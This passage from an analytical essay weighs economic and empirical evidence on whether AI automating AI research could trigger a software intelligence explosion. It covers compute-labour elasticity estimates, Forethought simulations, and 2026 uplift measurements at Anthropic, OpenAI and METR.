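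The cited range comes from studies of the whole US economy. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87. This elasticity, written σ, measures how much companies change their mix of capital and labour when the relative prices of the two change. At a σ of 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads companies to use about 0.5 per cent more capital per worker. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ of 0.45 gives a ρ of −1.22, and a σ of 0.87 gives −0.15. Knoblach and colleagues rejected a σ of exactly one, which corresponds to a ρ of 0. A team that included Havranek and Kolcunova also rejected it in a later meta-analysis.

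But capital in these studies means lorries, offices and machine tools, and nobody has shown that chips and AI researchers combine in the same way. The range is therefore an estimate by analogy with the wider economy. The weights of ½ are also an assumption made for convenience. If compute had a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.15 would fall from about 100 to about 15.

### What AI companies' spending implies

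In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research. They collected data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If compute and labour replace each other easily, companies should have shifted their spending heavily towards compute.

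By this measure they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so a tenfold rise in wages relative to chip prices went with a 380-fold rise in research compute per employee. When σ is above one, research effort has no ceiling, and an explosion requires only that r exceed one.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since larger models may need larger tests. By this measure, a company whose research compute grows tenfold gains nothing if its training runs also grow tenfold. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, yet wages became a smaller share of spending. Companies that spend a growing share on something as it gets more expensive probably cannot do without it, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in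 the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions.

The same fall in the wage share leads to opposite answers because the input that replaced wages can be measured in two ways. It was getting cheaper per unit of raw compute but more expensive per near-frontier experiment. The answers still differed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data and the method.

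| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the σ of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of one. It implies a ρ of −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 300. With σ below one, lasting acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

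The data for near-frontier experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, as a control and, divided by three, as research compute. The estimate therefore depends on how headcount moved with prices and training compute, not on any observations of experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong". Their first specification has somewhat better data, but it leaves out the growth in model size that makes the objection plausible.

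### Ways around the bottleneck

Davidson had answered the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a LessWrong post that Whitfill and Wu cite as a summary of the debate. One of his replies is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments on such models.

Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help with experiments near the frontier. A company can use the better algorithm in its largest model too, and a test at that scale still takes as many chips as before. So the reply works only if researchers can learn enough from smaller models. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a factor x, which is 1,000 if a run a thousandth of the size gives reliable results. A constant x doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. But if AI researchers kept getting better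 at predicting large runs from small ones, x would rise and the bottleneck would ease without any new chips.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds an argument from history. Computing power grew, but so did the largest models, so the number of experiments at their scale did not increase. Software kept improving anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, because the researchers companies hired would then have added nothing and progress should have slowed. The history is weaker evidence against the bottleneck objection in general, because the number of smaller experiments did grow, and some of the progress may have come from them.

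Researchers could also shift to work that needs few large experiments. Davidson and Houlden think post-training work, such as improving prompts and tools, is much less limited by experiments, though they allow that its returns may diminish steeply until somebody trains a new base model.

Another argument they mention starts by estimating how much slower progress would be if a leading company had a thirtieth of its researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly. If the slowdown would be very large, the argument goes, the reverse change should bring a very large speed-up. But the two effects are not symmetric when there is a bottleneck. At a ρ of −1.22, cutting labour 900-fold would slow research about 500-fold, while increasing it 900-fold would speed research up only 1.8-fold.

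Interviews with AI researchers are more informative. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would be 40 per cent slower. The formula with equal weights predicts a slowdown of 71 to 83 per cent over the cited range of ρ. If the researchers are right, the weight on compute should be much less than a half. But they were guessing about their own work, and a company that lost nine tenths of its compute might slow down more than one person would.

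### A simulation of the whole course

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought estimates how far a software explosion would run. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays constant from then on. They assume that software, measured by the number of equally useful AI workers that can run in parallel, had recently been doubling every three months and accounted for half of all AI progress.

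The simulation repeatedly draws four inputs at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, after allowing for the share of progress that comes from labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

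With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, or about 3 per cent less time at the median values. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software. In the median case, r drops below one a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress slows from then on.

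Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. For comparison, they note that ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. The next table gives their results beside a simpler calculation that holds the initial speed-up constant. In the simpler calculation, making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires it to advance twenty times as fast.

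| Progress | Probability in the simulation | Probability from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities are almost what the assumed initial speed-up would give without any feedback, because acceleration in some runs roughly cancels out deceleration in others. Feedback matters much more for the four-month results, because progress that fast requires AI researchers to improve their own software. The 60 per cent probability of three years of progress in one therefore mainly reflects a judgement about how much a 900-fold increase in labour would help at the start.

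That judgement depends on the same bottleneck. The simulation sets ρ to zero, so a shortage of compute makes extra labour less valuable but never caps the speed-up. With equal weights on compute and labour and a ρ of −1.22, the initial speed-up could not exceed 1.8, which is below the lowest value the simulation allows. Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. Their simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, but it also assumes a ρ of zero.

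Readers of Davidson's work complained that the range for r was too wide to predict much, and asked for an estimate of ρ. He agreed that separating the contributions of compute and researchers would be valuable, but found it very hard because both had grown at the same time. As in Eth and Davidson's estimate, the median r of 1.2 includes a doubling for new abilities, based on toy experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the median would be 0.6.

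Davidson and Houlden are least confident in their estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guessed that the first AI able to replace researchers would take about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of a hundred. They added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. Part of this comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which implies that the brain gets far too little data for its size. It has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. But the law describes transformers trained on text and may not hold for brains. The largest documented gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is only about a hundredfold, over three years.

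They also tested a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before it can replace researchers. In this version, the median r rises to 1.7 and the limits are three years further off. The chance of making ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, while the chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changes, at 59 per cent. Other forecasters disagree with the paper in both directions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithms. On a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

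### Loops that include chips and the economy

Fixed compute is a deliberately cautious assumption, because AI systems could also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gave a probability of about 50 per cent that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for expanded chip production. The two more likely routes are probably also slower, because they depend on new chips.

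These loops can reinforce one another. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and each doubling of research input doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and chip performance 0.7 times. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. But both increase the amount of AI research a company can do, and together they double it 1.3 times, which is enough.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for explosive growth. Their model has many research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector raises research productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

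In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI, with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 per cent automated, growth became infinite within six years. A simplified calculation suggests why even 5 per cent might matter. Suppose software has an r of 0.8 and chips have an r of 5, as the study of chip density implied. If AI does 5 per cent of chip research, doubling the amount of AI research might increase effective chip research by only 0.05 of a doubling. At an r of 5, chips would still improve by 0.25 of a doubling. Adding the 0.8 from software gives 1.05, just above the threshold.

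Transistor density may overstate the gain in research, though, and an r of 3 for chips would lower the total to 0.95. Davidson and colleagues also conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition matters because a task that AI cannot yet do limits research much as a shortage of chips does. Their result therefore resolves the compute objection only for an explosion that includes the rest of the economy, and does not show how far software could go on existing chips.

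### Experiments on compute and labour

Historical data are unlikely to reveal the elasticity, because companies added staff, chips and larger models at the same time. Whitfill and Wu planned randomized controlled trials to measure it directly. A trial could, for example, randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and give them the same problem and the same amount of time. Random assignment matters because successful teams attract larger budgets, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

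A trial that only doubled the number of researchers would find it almost impossible to distinguish a ρ of −0.15, which implies a ceiling of 100, from a ρ of 0, which implies no ceiling. With compute fixed and equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 32 per cent at a ρ of −1.22, 40 per cent at −0.15 and 41 per cent at 0. The trial would need a much larger imbalance between researchers and compute, and the easiest way to create one is to take compute away. Researchers left with a hundredth of their usual compute should keep about 2 per cent of their progress at a ρ of −1.22, 7 per cent at −0.15 and 10 per cent at 0.

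No results from such a trial appear to have come out by October 2026, when Tadepalli still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility of a bottleneck. Another kind of experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues comes closest. Since the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, a laboratory that compared designs only in single small runs could have overlooked the most valuable invention of the period. Checking the study's extrapolations at full scale would take about as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organizations besides the AI companies can afford.

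## Measuring the feedback loop inside AI companies (2026)

AI companies are also the only organizations that can observe from the inside how AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. Most of these figures describe uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research. But a large uplift doesn't show that returns are above one. A tool that made every researcher ten times as fast but never improved would raise the pace of research only once.

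### From uplift to the strength of the loop

The loop depends on how much uplift rises when software improves. Let ε be the elasticity of research input to the level of software, with human staff and chips held fixed. At an ε of 0.3, software that is 1 per cent better adds 0.3 per cent to research input. In the growth equation, software grows at the rate c·A^(−β)·E^λ. If research input E is proportional to A^ε, that rate is proportional to

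A^(λε − β).

Progress accelerates when λε is larger than β. Since r, the returns to software research, equals λ/β, the condition is

ε·r > 1.

If r is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, their product is 0.45, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding staff or chips. If ε is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2, and progress accelerates even without these additions. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, ε is one and only r matters.

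A company with a smaller uplift can have a stronger feedback loop. Suppose two companies both have an r of 1.5. The first gained a fourfold uplift while its software became a thousand times as efficient, so its ε is ln 4/ln 1,000, or 0.2, and its ε·r is 0.3. The second gained only a 1.7-fold uplift, but from a single doubling of efficiency, so its ε is 0.77 and its ε·r is about 1.15.

When companies keep adding staff and chips, as real ones do, feedback multiplies the long-run pace of software progress by 1/(1 − ε·r), just as it multiplied the gains from human research when k was below one. The pace doubles when ε·r is 0.5 and becomes five times as fast when it is 0.8. A company could therefore sustain twice the pace of software progress with a loop only half as strong as a self-sustaining one.

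### The calculation behind "not currently strong enough"

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to quantify this condition. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in incompatible ways. Two of them, who work at METR, write in a note on the paper that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, others only to growth faster than exponential, and others to development without people. The paper instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. This is a much stricter condition, since growth can be faster than exponential without doing so, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows.

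In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. They also modelled ways for an acceleration to end. If training consists of two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's computing needs to zero would only double efficiency, producing a temporary "growth spurt". AI could also improve rapidly at tasks a computer can check, including much of AI research, but slowly at everything else.

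The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues assumed that r is one and estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence of any uplift at that time. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about fourfold, or 9 per cent per point, which gives an ε·r of 0.56.

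The table repeats the calculation for other uplifts over those 16 points and other values of r.

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | ε·r if r = 0.5 | ε·r if r = 1 | ε·r if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.92 |

The published estimates of r cover this whole range, so the conclusion depends on r as much as on the uplift. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, a true fourfold uplift would put the loop just above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and an uplift on people's own tasks is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole.

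Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose uplift reached twofold over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

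They suggest also estimating the gain per point from research budgets, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects how well a better model substitutes for more copies. To reach 15 per cent per point, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, or all of it if the factor is 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1 per cent or less.

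### What the companies count

Companies publish figures about code most readily. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its code base, in May 2026. It also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If 1 per cent more code adds a third of a per cent to research, then eight times the code doubles research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them gave an uplift above twofold. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. The assumption is doubtful, because people have less reason to keep code short when a machine writes it.

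In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the resulting speed-up to 1.35-fold. Any further speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead. The rise in the share is more relevant to the feedback loop than its level, but converting it into a value for ε requires knowing what the newly automated work had cost.

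OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the research priorities. The company made the measurements itself, and a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028.

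Anthropic's staff surveys come closest to measuring uplift directly. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and judged that the survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### Controlled tests and outside surveys

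METR itself had found the clearest example of that problem. In an early 2025 experiment, it randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do tasks with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. With AI, developers from the original group now took 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more, and new recruits took 4 per cent less.

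Neither of the later results differs significantly from zero. They are probably also too low, because some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI had dropped out of the experiment. People become less willing to work without AI as they depend on it more, so randomized trials get harder to run as the uplift grows.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on people's impressions. In one by METR (2026), technical workers put the median increase in the value of their work at 1.4- to 2-fold, and the increase in speed at threefold. They also gave a rare estimate of how uplift changes over time, putting the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecasting 2.5-fold for March 2027. If ECI rose by 15 points over that first year, each point added about 3 per cent. With an r of one, ε·r would be about 0.19. However, most respondents don't do frontier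 AI research, and people inside the leading companies had better models and more computing power to run them.

None of these measures tests whether AI can do research by itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the amount of code produced can rise quickly while people still choose what to test and judge what the results mean.

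METR measured returns to spending on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Interviews with people who had worked on the problem suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but that their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. They compare this to picking the apples within easy reach. If the same holds for AI research generally, running more of the same agents adds little, and progress depends on how many new improvements each better model can find. The result comes from a single run on one problem, which is thin evidence for such a general conclusion.

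### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has a safety threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

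METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed from the same visit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

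The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that it may fall because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

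Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included data from newer models. According to the article, METR thinks its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

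METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster.

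A twofold acceleration is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, two months earlier, that the loop was too weak. If software had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software must now be advancing three times as fast for total progress to have doubled. If software progress has settled at that pace, ε·r is 0.67, or about 0.53 after allowing for the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes. Both values are close to the 0.56 in the earlier calculation and well below one.

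But the pace may not have settled. Any loop stronger than these values imply, including one with an ε·r above one, would also pass through the threefold pace as it sped up. Another year of software progress near the present pace would point to a loop below the threshold, while a continued rise would leave the question open for longer. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the visit.

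In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, their estimate was half that. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, uplift should double about every 4.5 points of ECI, so these answers imply an ε·r above one if the new model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answer them with little thought and partly because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

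### Competing estimates of the loop

Estimates from outside the companies are mostly lower. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That corresponds to an ε·r of 0.1 to 0.2, similar to the value implied by METR's survey of technical workers. A loop of that strength would speed up software progress by at most a quarter, which would be hard to reconcile with METR's assessment unless METR is badly wrong about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

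Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should add less speed than the one before, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. The last reason was a fair reading of the public data in September, but Anthropic's unreleased models are now evidence against it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but argue that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. They conclude from a model of the loop that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. That conclusion is about r, and a low r would keep the loop below the threshold even if uplift kept rising.

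AI progress could accelerate for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well they predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress without making AI better at finding the next method.

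Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, expects friction to keep the loop weak. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each extra agent also adds less. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four, but few people could usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Managers still decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

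In terms of the loop, Lambert predicts that ε will fall as uplift grows. He bases this on experience of how companies train models, and the NanoGPT result supports it. The argument's weak point is that most of the friction comes from people directing AI, and would shrink if AI also learned to choose the tasks. Lambert expects the same limit to apply to models, because they resemble one another and tend to propose the same solutions.

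The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters take METR's assessment as a sign that ε is rising, shortened its timelines in November. Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay had argued for a gradual takeoff, also shortened his. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause. Both revisions respond to the same largely redacted assessment, so neither adds independent evidence about the loop. The reaction also shows how little forecasters had known about the companies' internal progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

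The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, which Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also signed, is mainly about a later stage, when AI can do all AI research. At that stage ε is one, so their conclusion depends on r and on the supply of computing power for experiments. They can agree with Naam that today's loop is weak and still expect an explosion, provided AI takes over the remaining research tasks. They think that within the next few years AI might fully automate projects that now take people months.

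The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this could happen quickly, because AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. He sees AI research as similar work, where a persistent system can collect many easy gains that people have missed. Cunningham and colleagues used the same picture, of apples within reach, to explain why agents stopped improving. Patel's argument is strongest for research where a computer can check each result, such as formal proofs, and weaker for new training methods, which are expensive to test.
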